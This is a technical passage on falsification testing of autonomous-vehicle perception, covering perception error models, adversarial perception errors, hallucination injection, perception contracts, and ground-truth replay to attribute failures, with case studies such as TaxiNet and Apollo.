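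A distance estimate has no opposite, so engineers can instead assume a largest error and simulate two extremes, with every estimate too long or too short by that amount. Which extreme is worse depends on the requirement, because late braking endangers the car in front, while unnecessary braking endangers the one behind. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) report that overestimating distances by 20% delayed braking by half a second on average, while underestimating them made emergency braking 46% more frequent. The preprint does not name its simulator, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but both effects are in the expected direction.

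Constant errors can also be milder than changing ones. Suppose the true gap is a steady 20 metres and the estimate may be off by up to one metre. If the network always returns 19 or always returns 21, the car still computes the correct closing speed of zero. If the estimate jumps from 21 to 19 between two frames 0.1 seconds apart, the obstacle appears to approach at 20 metres per second. Unless the software smooths the estimates, the car may brake hard for no reason, even though every estimate is within the permitted error.

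With several objects, a network can also be wrong about some and right about others. Suppose a car 2 metres wide has to pass between two cyclists 4 metres apart. If its network detects both cyclists or neither, the car stays in the middle, with a metre to spare on each side. If it detects only the cyclist on the left, the car may move more than a metre to the right to give that cyclist more room, and hit the other one. Both extremes are safe, and this time the failure requires only that the network miss one object, with no change in its detections over time.

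For some planners, missing everything is still the worst case within a frame. In *Check Your Blind Spots*, Pham Cong, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) study braking controllers in which each object requires a certain amount of braking and the controller applies the largest amount required. Missing an object can lower that amount but cannot raise it, so the car brakes least when its network misses every object. This guarantee doesn't hold for planners that steer around cyclists.

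The paper itself aims to decide which parts of a camera image need high resolution. Its method inserts a hypothetical object at each point of a grid on the road and computes whether the planner's action would change. The points where it would change are a single-frame counterpart of the region of uncertainty. Inserting objects one at a time is enough if objects that change nothing individually cannot change the action together. Pham Cong and colleagues prove that this condition holds for their braking controllers and for planners that choose among fixed paths by each path's worst obstacle. The condition fails for planners that add up the objects' demands, because two objects that would not trigger braking separately may trigger it together.

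A detector that misses everything is easy to simulate, but an always-wrong detector must also report objects that don't exist, and it could report any number of them anywhere. The lower end of the bracket therefore depends on which false detections engineers choose to include.

### The same bracket for a network in the checker

When the network is in the checker, its errors cannot affect the car's motion. Engineers can therefore evaluate the formula twice on the same recorded trace, once with the learned predicate set to true in every frame and once with it set to false.

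One example is the requirement "whenever a pedestrian is in the lane, the car is at least 5 metres away", where the network detects the pedestrian and the simulator provides the distance. If the network never detects a pedestrian, every trace satisfies the requirement, and if it detects one in every frame, the requirement becomes G(dist(t) ≥ 5). A trace whose distance never falls below 5 metres therefore passes whatever the network outputs, and cannot become a spurious counterexample. In the remaining traces, the network's output matters only in frames where the distance is below 5 metres, so a person would have to review only those frames.

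This version of the bracket is exact if the predicate is always negated in the formula or never negated. Minimum and maximum never decrease when one of their inputs increases, so the two extreme evaluations then enclose the result of every pattern in between. The pedestrian requirement meets this condition because, written as "not p, or q", it contains the predicate only in negated form.

Some requirements use both the predicate and its negation. For example, "the robot never drops the cup" is violated if "the gripper is holding the cup" is true in one frame and false in the next. A network that returns the same value in every frame produces no violation, but a single wrong output in the middle of a successful run is enough to produce a spurious counterexample.

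### Starting from perception failures

A search can also start with perception failures and then measure their effect on the car. Pham, Yang and Yang (2024) took this approach in *Perception-Guided Fuzzing for Simulated Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, using a tool called SimsV to test version 7.0 (2021) of Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software, in the LGSVL simulator. SimsV adds, removes, swaps, moves or turns pedestrians and vehicles in a scene, or changes their speed. It keeps the new scene for further changes if it activates new neurons in Apollo's networks or, in another setting, if it increases the number of undetected obstacles. The simulator records every obstacle's position, so SimsV can identify what Apollo missed without using a network.

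The tool ran 1,200 five-second simulations. With camera and LiDAR combined and the search guided by neurons, the median run had an average detection rate of 80% of frames for vehicles and 30% for pedestrians. The researchers then selected runs in which a missed or phantom obstacle was close to the car or its path and extended them to 45 seconds. They report that 11 runs ended badly, but the cases they list add up to 13, possibly because some runs count twice: eight collisions, one unnecessary stop and four wrong destinations. Since they extended only selected runs, the result does not show what share of perception failures is dangerous.

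In one collision, Apollo never detected a deer crossing the road. It did not crash when the deer was replaced with a pedestrian of normal height. In another collision, Apollo planned a path that accounted for a pedestrian, then failed to detect her for a few frames and planned a new path without her. It had detected her in 45% of frames over four seconds, and it detected her in every frame during the last half second, which was too late to stop. Testing single images would show that Apollo sometimes misses this pedestrian, but not that a few misses at the wrong moment would change its path.

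SimsV needs no assumption about which pattern of errors is worst, because it uses the errors Apollo actually makes. But it may collect many failures in places where they cannot matter, and the region of uncertainty would exclude those places in advance. One could combine the two approaches by running the perception search mostly inside that region, with some runs outside it to test the bracket.

*MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) searches for the perception failure and the collision together. It looks for collisions in which one chosen module, such as perception, made errors shortly before the crash while prediction, planning and control worked correctly. Its score rises with the chosen module's error, and falls with the other modules' average error and the distance to the nearest object. In tests of the driving software Pylot in the CARLA simulator, it found an average of 55.3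 such collisions for perception, compared with 18.3 for the best of three other search methods.

Ordinary searches rarely find collisions caused by perception alone. In a preliminary experiment, perception was the only module at fault in 9 of the 98 collisions found by one existing tool and 6 of the 265 found by another. MoDitector's stricter condition makes its results easier to interpret, but it also discards collisions in which several modules contributed. Pham and colleagues found that Apollo's failures often had such a chain of causes. For example, Apollo planned a path too close to a pedestrian it had not yet detected, and then failed to detect the pedestrian at close range.

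## Searching over perception errors instead of images

Perfect and always-wrong perception are extremes, and the errors of a real network lie in between. A falsifier can search over these errors directly, without producing images. At each step, the simulator lists the true objects and their positions. The falsifier distorts this list, for example by deleting a cyclist or moving a car by a metre, and gives it to the planner in place of perception's output. The car then moves, and the next step begins. The checker computes the robustness value from the true positions, so the distortion can cause a crash but can't make the checker report one that didn't happen.

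Skipping the images saves time. In *Simulation Driven Design and Test for Safety of AI Based Autonomous Vehicles*, an early proposal for searching over perception errors, Singh, Hari and colleagues estimate that simulations could run 100 to 1,000 times faster. Skipping the images also leaves fewer numbers to search. Five objects, each described by two position coordinates, a speed and a switch for "missed", need 6,000 numbers over 300 frames, compared with 1.8 million for the single image discussed earlier. The drawback is that the perception network no longer runs, so engineers have to specify which errors it could make.

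### What a perception error model contains

A perception error model turns ground truth into the faulty detections that a perception system might produce. *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) writes it as PEM(W) = W + ε, where W is the true state of the surroundings and ε is the error. Simple addition works for positions and speeds, but a missed or invented object changes the length of the list. A full model therefore needs several parts:

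- the probability of missing each object, which depends on its distance, size and how much of it is hidden
- the errors in position, heading, size and speed for objects that the network does detect
- false objects, including second copies of real ones
- how long each error lasts

Error models can easily leave out how errors persist from one frame to the next, because labelled recordings are often processed frame by frame. Suppose a detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames, at 10 frames per second. If the misses are independent, a gap of a second or more occurs about once in 35 years of video. If each miss has an 80% chance of continuing into the next frame, such a gap occurs about every 37 seconds. Both models have a 10% miss rate, but only testing with the second would reveal a planner that fails after a one-second gap.

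### Fitting the model to a detector

To fit a model of perception errors, engineers run the detector on labelled recordings and match each detection to a nearby labelled object. Unmatched labels count as misses, and unmatched detections as false objects. The differences within matched pairs give the position and speed errors. The matching rule affects the result. If it allows at most 2 metres between a detection and a labelled object, a detection that is 3 metres off counts as one miss and one false object, not as a large position error.

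The simplest model of perception errors uses one normal distribution and one miss rate per class of object. In *Attacking Motion Planners Using Adversarial Perception Errors*, Sadeghi, Lord and colleagues (2023) trained a small neural network instead. It predicts the chance of detection and a distribution of position errors from an object's class, position, size, heading and degree of occlusion. The distribution is a Student t, which gives large errors more probability than a normal distribution does. The network treats each object separately and does not generate detections of objects that don't exist.

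Some tools don't fit their perception errors to a detector. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) uses HighwayEnv, a simple traffic simulator with no perception software. Its tool adds errors to the car's lane position, its speed and the positions of nearby cars, and runs each scenario with and without them. The comparison can expose a fragile planner, but it gives no evidence that a particular detector makes these errors.

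### EMPERROR and learned planners

Hanselmann, Doll and colleagues (2025) built a more complete error model in *EMPERROR*. It processes all the objects and the map together, so it can produce duplicate detections and give a row of parked cars similar errors. They fitted it to three camera-based detectors on nuScenes, a collection of 1,000 real 20-second driving recordings.

The mismatch in precision between EMPERROR's detections and the real detector's was 15% to 32% smaller than with the best simpler model. Removing the part that generates false objects almost eliminated this advantage for the one detector on which the removal was tested. For errors in heading, EMPERROR was no better than the simpler models for two of the three detectors.

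The system under test was a simple planner that had learned from human driving. In EMPERROR, 32 random numbers per object determine the perception errors for that object. The search adjusts these numbers by gradient ascent to bring the planned path closer to another road user. Each number must stay within κ standard deviations of its mean, so a larger κ allows more unusual errors. The table shows the percentage of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within three seconds.

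| Detector | Its real output | Typical errors from the model | Search, κ = 1 | Search, κ = 2 | Search, κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40 | 3.56 | 4.27 | 5.09 | 5.88 |
| BEVFormer | 3.20 | 3.36 | 4.47 | 5.27 | 6.20 |
| StreamPETR | 3.40 | 3.58 | 4.77 | 5.35 | 6.28 |

The first two columns are close, which suggests the model is a reasonable substitute for the detectors in ordinary scenes. The paper's headline figure, an 85% increase in collisions, is the rise from 3.36% to 6.20% for BEVFormer, or about three more collisions per 100 scenes. The planner made each plan from one set of detections and never executed it, so some of these collisions would probably not happen in closed loop.

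### High detection scores that end in a crash

Sadeghi and colleagues searched for what they called adversarial perception errors, which make the car crash but barely lower a standard quality score, the nuScenes detection score (NDS). Perfect detections score 1. Half of the score measures how well the detector finds objects without reporting ones that aren't there, and the other half measures how accurately it estimates properties such as position, size and heading.

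The search first hides one vehicle for the whole run. If the car crashes, the search shortens the hidden period as far as it can while the crash still happens. It then replaces some of the missed detections with slightly misplaced ones, and keeps each change that raises the score without preventing the crash. The method is called a "boundary attack" because it moves along the border between crashing and not crashing.

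The experiment used two planners without neural networks in the CARLA simulator. The researchers first tuned the system, using an error model fitted to BEVFusion, one of the best detectors at the time, until 100 random samples of errors per task caused no collision. The search still found a crash in all five tasks.

| Task | Missed detections | Mean position error | NDS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a car in its lane | 148 of 475 | 0.06 m | 0.81 |
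| Follow a car that overtakes another | 67 of 682 | below 0.01 m | 0.94 |
| Overtake a parked car | 22 of 728 | 0.10 m | 0.96 |
| Turn right | 27 of 627 | 0.02 m | 0.97 |
| Turn left | 1 of 390 | 0.06 m | 0.98 |

Most of these scores are higher than 99% of BEVFusion's scores on real recordings. Tuning produced no collisions, but this doesn't contradict the crashes, because 100 samples without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to about 3%.

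### Hallucination injection

The third design uses errors that engineers choose by hand. *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026, revised from an October 2025 paper) calls any false perception a hallucination. Its framework can scale all distances by the same factor, rotate the positions of vehicles, add phantom vehicles, remove real ones, blank out a region or delay the information. An error can be permanent, with one random draw deciding whether it is active for the whole run, or intermittent, with a new draw in every cycle of about 15 milliseconds.

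In the test, a car had to cross a one-way street without traffic lights while five cars with the right of way approached. Nascimento and colleagues ran 8,695 simulations without injected errors and 9,661 with them. The errors tripled the odds of a collision, from roughly 1% of runs to 4%. Missed vehicles and blind regions were the most dangerous, each raising the odds about fivefold.

The paper also reports that the errors reduced the smallest distance to another car from 8.62 to 7.02 metres on average, but this result is doubtful. In the conditions with permanent errors, the chance that an error was active ranged from 1% to 50% and averaged about 18%, and the distance fell by an average of 1.73 metres. If the errors alone caused this, the distance would have had to fall by about 9.5 metres in the runs with an active error, which is more than the 8.62 metres available. The runs without an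 active error must therefore also have differed from the baseline. The collision results are more credible, because the odds of a collision did not change significantly when errors were rare and rose to 8.5 times the baseline when the chance of an error was 50%.

### Why average detection metrics do not predict crashes

Detection metrics average over many objects and frames, but a crash may depend on only a few of them. In the left-turn crash found by Sadeghi and colleagues, the mean position error was 0.06 metres over 389 detections. That adds up to about 23 metres, enough for a dozen errors of almost 2 metres each. Position error counts for a tenth of the NDS, so this mean lowers the score by only about 0.006. The errors in these crashes clustered at moments when the car was close to another vehicle, while the detections of uninvolved vehicles were mostly perfect.

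Sadeghi and colleagues also tried a score that penalizes the longest continuous gap in any object's detections. This is sensible because trackers can bridge short gaps, but the left-turn crash scores 0.99. Any metric that ignores the planner has this weakness, because the harm an error does depends on what the car is about to do.

Nascimento and colleagues found that errors of the same size can affect safety differently. Rotating the perceived positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.2, while rotating them 25° to the left had no significant effect. Adding or removing the first car in the row multiplied the odds by 6.1, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to about a quarter of the baseline. These numbers depend on the direction and timing of the traffic at this one intersection, but a metric that measures only the size of the rotation would give both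 directions the same score.

### Errors the real detector never makes

A search over perception errors can also produce false results, because it can find crashes caused by errors that the real detector would never make. These crashes are not spurious counterexamples, since the car does crash according to the simulation's ground truth. They reveal a weakness in the planner, but they are not evidence that the complete car could crash in this way.

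The easiest remedy is to limit the search to physically plausible errors. Singh and colleagues suggest excluding errors that place a vehicle in the sky or off the road, because the car's software could easily recognize them. But real perception systems make physically impossible errors. In the KITTI output discussed earlier, a pedestrian's identity number jumped 370 pixels in 0.04 seconds. If the car's software doesn't check for such errors, excluding them from the search hides a real hazard.

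A limit on likelihood removes errors to which the error model assigns low probability. In the EMPERROR experiment, tightening κ from 3 to 1 eliminated 56% to 69% of the collisions that the search had added. Some of the eliminated collisions may have been impossible with the real detector, but the experiment does not show how many.

The limit is also a crude measure of plausibility, because it applies to each number separately. For one object, a random draw from the model has all 32 numbers within one standard deviation only about five times in a million, so κ = 1 excludes nearly everything the model normally generates. Setting κ = 3 allows about 92% of draws, but it also allows a combination in which all 32 numbers are three standard deviations from the mean, which would almost never occur by chance. Hanselmann and colleagues reduce this problem by adding a penalty for unlikely combinations.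 They also found that the errors in successful attacks were no larger than the detector's real ones, but they compared position, heading and speed separately, so this doesn't show that the detector would combine the errors in the same way.

Even a likely-looking sequence of errors may belong to a very rare kind of failure. Suppose a crash depends on ten position errors, each equally likely to take any value between −1 and 1 metre. All sequences have the same likelihood, so no likelihood limit can exclude any of them. If the crash requires each error to fall within a particular 10-centimetre range, its probability is 0.05¹⁰, or about one in ten trillion. The crashes found by the boundary attack may also be of a rare kind. Their likelihoods were higher than those of at least 95% of real recordings, but when Sadeghi and colleagues changed the errors slightly at random, the share of runs that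 still crashed fell quickly. They conclude that they cannot show whether the total probability of such failures is acceptable.

A model fitted to data also handles rare errors poorly. An error that occurs in one frame in 10,000 has a 61% chance of not appearing in 5,000 independent frames. The model may then assign it zero probability, although it may be the error that causes a crash. More recordings help, especially if they cover the places and weather in which the car will drive, but labelling them is expensive.

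The most convincing remedy is to find an image on which the real detector makes the same error, or a similar one that also causes the crash. This requires the rendering that the method was meant to avoid. A failed search is only weak evidence that the error is spurious, because the error may occur in a scene that the simulator cannot render or the search did not reach. Engineers who discard every error without a matching image will therefore miss some real hazards. None of the three designs includes a search for matching images, whereas compositional falsification ends by putting the real classifier back into the car.

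### Perception contracts

Engineers can also work from the other direction and calculate which errors the controller has to tolerate. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, use a perception contract for this. For every true state x, such as a distance to the car ahead, the contract M gives a set M(x) of permitted perception outputs. It has to meet two conditions:

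- **Conformance:** in the conditions that the contract covers, the real perception system's output is always in M(x).
- **Correctness:** if the car is in a chosen set of safe states, the controller keeps it there, whichever output in M(x) it receives.

In an invented example, a car travels at v = 10 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle and brakes at b = 5 metres per second squared, so it needs v²/(2b) = 10 metres to stop. It has to stop at least 5 metres from the obstacle. The car receives a new estimate of the distance every 0.1 seconds, or every metre at this speed. Once an estimate is D = 20 metres or less, the car brakes until it stops.

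To leave 5 metres, the car has to start braking at a true distance of at least 15 metres. With perfect estimates, it starts somewhere between 20 and 19 metres, depending on when the frames arrive. If the estimate can be too long by up to E metres, braking may start E metres later. If the network can also miss the obstacle in up to k consecutive frames, braking may start another k metres later. The worst case is safe if 19 − E − k ≥ 15, so the contract is

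E + k ≤ 4.

The controller can tolerate an estimate that is 4 metres too long if there are no misses, or 2 metres too long with two misses in a row. In general, with a frame every Δt seconds and a required gap τ, the condition is

E + k·v·Δt ≤ D − v·Δt − v²/(2b) − τ.

At 12 metres per second, the right-hand side is −0.6, so the car may stop only 4.4 metres from the obstacle even with perfect perception. Engineers therefore have to change the controller first.

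Once engineers have proved that a contract is correct, they can run the perception network on images and look for outputs that break it, without simulating the whole drive. They can also use the contract to judge whether perception or control was at fault. An output that breaks the contract doesn't necessarily cause a crash, though, because the bound assumes that the worst timing and the largest error occur together.

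For a complex planner, it may be impossible to derive such a formula. Singh and colleagues propose finding the boundary by simulating many sequences of errors in a scenario and recording which ones leave the vehicle safe. The requirements can then differ between, say, a busy intersection and a quiet rural road. But the boundary is approximate, because the simulations cover only a small part of the possible sequences.

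### Correcting perception during a drive

Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse while the car is driving. The car infers a set of true states that could have produced perception's output, and the controller acts on the most dangerous of them. In the braking example without misses, an estimate of 20 metres could mean a true distance of only 16, so the car would act as if it were 16 metres away. They prove that, under some assumptions about the controller and the measure of danger, the car stays safe if the true state is always in the inferred set.

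Since they could not derive the set for a real network, they trained a second neural network on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs. They then tested 54 simulated scenarios in which a car had to stay in its lane behind another vehicle. The scenarios combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. All 54 runs were safe with perfect perception, but only the nine in clear weather were safe when YOLOv8n detected the vehicle ahead and LaneNet detected the lane.

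The correction made 33 of the other 45 runs safe (73%), and those drives took only 2.8% longer on average. Miao and colleagues traced the remaining 12 failures to moments when the true state was outside the inferred set. On separate test data, the set contained the true state in 91.2% of cases. If the errors were independent, the chance of ten correct sets in a row would be 40%, so the proof probably does not apply to most of the drives from start to finish. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had no failures on the same roads and in the same weather. The controller therefore also seems to affect whether a wrong set leads to a violation.

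## Replaying a failure with ground-truth perception

When a simulated car crashes after a series of perception errors, ground-truth replay reruns the scenario with correct detections to test whether those errors mattered. This makes sense only if the crash was real, so the engineer first has to rule out a spurious report in a separate step.

### The replay step by step

1. Keep the failing scenario exactly as it was, including the weather, the time of day, the scripts of the other road users and any random seeds.
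2. Run it again without changes and confirm that the failure recurs. If it doesn't, a later pass with correct detections proves little, because the car might have passed anyway.
3. Run it a third time. At every step, the simulator writes a list of the true objects in the format that the perception system would have used, and the planner receives this list instead of the network's output. The rest of the car's software runs as before.
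4. Let this run continue in closed loop to the end, evaluate the requirement on the simulator's state, and compare the result with the original failure.

The second step is easy to skip, but Gao and colleagues included it when they corrected driving models' plans at junctions. They first applied a correction that changed nothing, and it reproduced the stored run exactly.

If the car meets the requirement when the same scenario is replayed with correct detections, the original failure depended on the perception errors. The replay doesn't show which object or frame was decisive. It also doesn't prove that the planner is good, since a more cautious planner might have met the requirement despite the errors.

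If the car fails again, correct perception would not have prevented the failure. The engineer then has to examine the planner and the controller, and check whether the scenario had any safe outcome. The perception network may still have made serious errors in the original run, but the car would have failed without them.

The substitute for perception should differ from the network only in accuracy. Suppose the network takes 0.2 seconds to process an image, while the simulator's list of objects arrives immediately. A car travelling at 20 metres per second then reacts 4 metres earlier in the replay, and this alone may prevent the crash. The list should also leave out objects that the car's sensors could not have detected. If it includes a child hidden behind a van, the car brakes before the child comes into view, and the engineer wrongly blames the network for missing the child.

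Even a properly matched replay can't show whether a failure came from the network or from the images it received. *RECAST* (2026) describes tests in which the same planner faced the same vehicle movements, but different methods rendered the other vehicle. The outcomes differed between methods, so it warns that rendering errors can cause failures in closed loop. If a network misses a car because it was badly rendered, the replay with true positions will pass, even though the network might have recognized a real car.

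### Why a recorded log is not enough

The replay has to rerun the simulation, because the car's recorded motion does not respond to the planner's new commands. Feeding correct detections to the planner along the recorded trace would take less computation, but it would not change the outcome. Suppose a car approached a stationary obstacle at 10 metres per second, its network missed the obstacle, and the car hit it. Given correct detections, the planner commands braking 20 metres from the obstacle. A tenth of a second later, the car in the log is a metre closer and has not slowed down, and the trace ends in a collision whatever the planner does.

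The engineer learns that the planner would have started to brake at 20 metres, but not whether the car would have stopped, because the same first command could lead to either outcome. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it needs 10 metres and stops in time. If a fault limits it to 2 metres per second squared, it needs 25 metres and hits the obstacle at about 4.5 metres per second.

*A Systematic Mapping Study on the Debugging of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Shaw, Pennada and colleagues, 2026) describes this feedback as a central difficulty in finding the causes of driving failures, because each module may run hundreds or thousands of times in one scenario.

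Replaying a log is still useful for inspecting individual images. *Cam2Sim* (2026) rebuilds recorded drives in the CARLA simulator. It can move the car along its recorded path frame by frame, so engineers can compare simulated images with the originals from the same viewpoints. It can also let the driving software control the car, as ground-truth replay requires.

Some simulations combine the two modes. In *DriveE2E*, the car under test moves freely and receives newly generated images, while all other road users repeat their recorded movements. When an engineer replays a failure with correct detections, the car may brake earlier than it did originally, and a vehicle behind it may hit it because that vehicle cannot react. The replay then also ends in a collision, so comparing only the two verdicts would not reveal that this collision is different from the one the engineer set out to explain.

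### Checking the report first

Unlike ground-truth replay, which changes what the car perceives, re-evaluation changes what the checker uses to judge the run. The engineer keeps the recorded trace and recomputes the formula from the simulator's true positions, without rerunning the car. Kapoor and colleagues define a ground-truth monitor that evaluates a formula on the true states of a run, and they use it as the standard for their image-based monitor.

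Confusing the two operations can lead engineers to look for a fault that doesn't exist. In the earlier roadside-camera example, glare made the checker report a violation although the car had stopped 6 metres from the obstacle. Re-evaluating the 5-metre requirement with the actual distance gives 6 − 5 = +1, so the counterexample is spurious.

Suppose the engineer skips this check and starts with a replay, leaving the learned checker in place. The car gets correct detections and again stops at 6 metres. The glare is still there, so the checker again reports a violation, and the engineer concludes that the planner or the controller is at fault. If the car instead stops at 8 metres, where the glare happens not to affect the checker's estimate, the checker reports no violation. The engineer then blames the car's perception for a violation that never happened.

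Re-evaluation should therefore come first, and every later run should also get its verdict from ground truth.

| Recorded run | Same scenario, unchanged | Same scenario, correct perception | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds | Not needed | Not needed | Spurious counterexample: examine the checker |
| Violated | Holds | Not yet informative | The failure does not recur reliably: repeat the runs |
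| Violated | Violated | Holds | Perception-caused failure: examine the detections |
| Violated | Violated | Violated | Correct perception is not enough: test the other components and look for a safe outcome |

This order also saves time. In their experiments with MoDitector, Wang and colleagues needed about 173 seconds to simulate a scenario. At that speed, two further runs for each of 50 reports would take almost five hours. If re-evaluation shows that 40 are spurious, the runs for the other ten would take less than one hour.

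Re-evaluation depends on a correct formula, and even formulas that read the simulator's state can be wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) mentions that LIBERO, a robot benchmark, had a test for whether one object was inside another that sometimes passed when it wasn't. A later version, LIBERO-X, replaced the test. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, presents one simple temporal formula for each kind of hazard but uses more elaborate versions in practice. Applied as written, most of the simple formulas would raise false alarms on some real traces and miss violations on others. If re-evaluation contradicts the checker, an engineer should look at the run before deciding which is wrong.

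### TaxiNet: every failure disappeared

The TaxiNet study by Fremont and colleagues is a good example of replay because the system had only two main components: a neural network that estimated the aircraft's position and a handwritten controller that steered it. Boeing supplied the system but at first didn't tell the Berkeley researchers which images it had used for training, so they could not guess where the gaps in the training data were.

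The aircraft satisfied its requirement in only 55.2% of the random runs. It started each run up to 8 metres from the centreline and pointed up to 30° away from the runway's direction. The researchers chose these limits so that it could always reach the centreline within the 10 seconds allowed, so every failure was avoidable.

The network outputs only two numbers, the distance from the centreline and the heading error, and the X-Plane flight simulator has the exact value of both. The researchers gave the controller these true values and reran the counterexamples. The aircraft satisfied the requirement every time, so the researchers attributed all the failures to the network.

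The conclusion is convincing because the checker used the simulator's record, which rules out spurious counterexamples, and the controller had handled the same starting positions. A controller that smoothed its inputs might have coped with some of the network's errors, but the replay could not test this.

### From the component to the shadow

Because the replay didn't show why the network made these errors, Fremont and colleagues plotted the robustness value against each search parameter. The aircraft did well in the late morning and consistently failed in the early morning, probably because of the dim light. It also veered off the runway between about 1,350 and 1,500 metres from the start, where another runway crosses and interrupts the painted lines.

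The effect of clouds was harder to explain. At 8 a.m., the aircraft did much worse under dark clouds than under a clear sky, but at 2 p.m. it did much worse under a clear sky. Too much light could not be the reason, since the network did very well at noon. The researchers compared images from different times and noticed that the aircraft's shadow enters the picture shortly after noon and moves across it during the afternoon. Clouds make the shadow much fainter.

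This observation led to the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the afternoon fluctuations disappeared once the simulator stopped drawing shadows. The sky was clear and the starting position fixed, so only the time of day varied within each series of runs. Like the replay, this experiment changed only one thing, but it changed the scene instead of the network's output. It could therefore identify what caused the network's errors, which the replay could not.

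### Retraining TaxiNet

The researchers then trained new versions of the network on the same number of images as the original.

| Training images | Requirement satisfied | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing's original set | 55.2% | 9.1% |
| Random scenes from the falsification program | 82% | 3.9% |
| Scenes spread evenly with the Halton sequence | 83% | 0.6% |
| Random scenes, with more from the start of the runway and the intersection | 86% | 0.5% |

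Retraining on new random scenes removed the dependence on time of day and clouds, but the aircraft still had trouble at the intersection. Training with more images from the intersection usually kept it on the runway, although it strayed several metres from the centreline. The network trained this way did worse on the rest of the runway than the other two retrained networks.

Adding images of known failures to an existing training set did not help. Fremont and colleagues took the version of the network that satisfied the requirement in 82% of runs, enlarged its training set by 20%, and continued training. The figure rose to 85% when the added scenes were ordinary ones, stayed at 82% when they came from a search that had concentrated on failures, and fell to 73% when they came from the intersection alone. Training a network on its failures can therefore make the whole system worse, even when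 engineers know that the network is at fault and where it fails.

TaxiNet was a prototype that Boeing didn't intend to deploy, and its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current networks are. Researchers still use it to develop methods for proving that a system is safe. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) simplifies TaxiNet's output to five classes of position and three of heading, and *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) uses a small version called TinyTaxiNet.

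### Finding the component in a driving system

Driving software has more components than TaxiNet, and an error in one can look like an error in another. *Towards Automated Driving Violation Cause Analysis in Scenario-Based Testing* (Wan, Huai and colleagues, 2024) automates the analysis for Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. Given a failing scenario, the tool identifies one component and one of its outputs, or "messages", as the cause. A component that sends ten messages per second produces 600 to 1,200 in a typical one- to two-minute run.

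The tool needs an idealized substitute for each component that it wants to rule out.

| Component | Its task | Idealized substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Detect objects around the car | True objects from the simulator |
| Prediction | Forecast how they will move | Their scripted paths |
| Localization | Estimate the car's own position | True position from the simulator |
| Control | Turn the plan into steering and braking | Simulator moves the car exactly along the planned path |
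| Planning | Choose the car's path and speed | None |

The tool has no substitute for the planning component because no known algorithm is certain to find the best plan in the time available. Wan and colleagues point out that if one existed, engineers would not need to test the planner for errors. The tool therefore tests planning indirectly, by replacing the other four components together and rerunning the scenario. If the violation still occurs, the tool attributes it to planning, which assumes that a safe plan existed.

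If the violation disappears, the planner can handle the scenario when the other components work correctly. The tool then replaces those components separately, in the order perception, prediction, control and localization, and reports the first one whose replacement prevents the violation.

Trying perception before prediction helps the tool identify the right component. In the Uber crash in Tempe, the software kept changing its label for the pedestrian, which led to wrong predictions of her path. The ideal prediction comes from the scenario's script and doesn't depend on the car's detections, so using it could prevent such a crash even though the original mistake was in perception. If the tool tried prediction first, it would wrongly identify prediction as the faulty component.

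### Finding the last useful correction

Once the tool has identified a component other than planning, it uses binary search to look for the last moment when correct output could still have prevented the violation. Each rerun halves the remaining range.

In an invented example, a car that needs 10 metres to stop travels at 10 metres per second toward a stationary obstacle 64 metres away. Its perception system sends a message after every metre and misses the obstacle each time.

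| Correct messages from number | Distance left | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | 32 m | Stops in time |
| 48 | 16 m | Stops in time |
| 56 | 8 m | Collision |
| 52 | 12 m | Stops in time |
| 54 | 10 m | Touches the obstacle |
| 53 | 11 m | Stops 1 m away |

After six reruns, the tool reports message 53. Checking all 64 messages in turn could have taken ten times as long. The method assumes that starting the correction earlier never makes the outcome worse, which is true of this car but not of every system.

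The network missed the obstacle from the start, so the error began before message 53. Wan and colleagues prefer the last useful correction because a perception system can reasonably miss a distant object, as long as it recognizes the object in time for the car to react. For planning, they instead report the first plan that breaks a driving rule, because a planner has to act before the car is so close to an obstacle that no safe plan is left. This check needs no further simulation, since the plan already contains the car's intended movements.

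In practice, two runs of Apollo never produce exactly the same messages, even in the same scenario, so the tool matches messages by the car's position, speed and acceleration. For example, it can treat two messages as equivalent if the car sent them from points about 10 centimetres apart while moving in the same way.

### What the Apollo results establish

Wan and colleagues looked for real bugs by searching 9,711 accepted code changes on GitHub for words such as "collision", and reconstructed six driving failures from the results. Two more came from PlanFuzz, an earlier testing tool. The team's analysis tool identified the right component and message in all eight cases.

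Seven of these eight bugs were in planning and one was in perception, so a program that always answered "planning" would have been right about seven of them. The result is decent evidence that the tool recognizes planning bugs, but only one real bug tested whether it can attribute a failure to perception.

The researchers also inserted faults by hand, such as missed objects, wrong distances and faulty steering commands. This gave 39 combinations of a fault and a collision scenario, 17 of them with perception faults. The tool identified the right component every time, and the right message in every case except one of the five control faults. In that case, it chose a message less than a second away from the faulty one, perhaps because the rerun didn't pass through the same states as the original.

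These numbers are less impressive than they look. The researchers created each fault by changing a component's output, and the tool tests that component by replacing the same output with correct values, which is almost certain to remove the fault. Each scenario also contained only one inserted fault, as the tool assumes, whereas real failures may have several causes.

The paper also reports that, for the real bugs, the tool reduces the material an engineer has to examine by at least 98.5%. This figure is 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of messages in the trace, so it depends only on n once the tool has found the right message. The time saved is more informative, since the tool took 2.2 to 3.8 minutes on the planning bugs and 17.2 minutes on the perception bug, whereas an experienced researcher often needs half a day or more to understand one trace.

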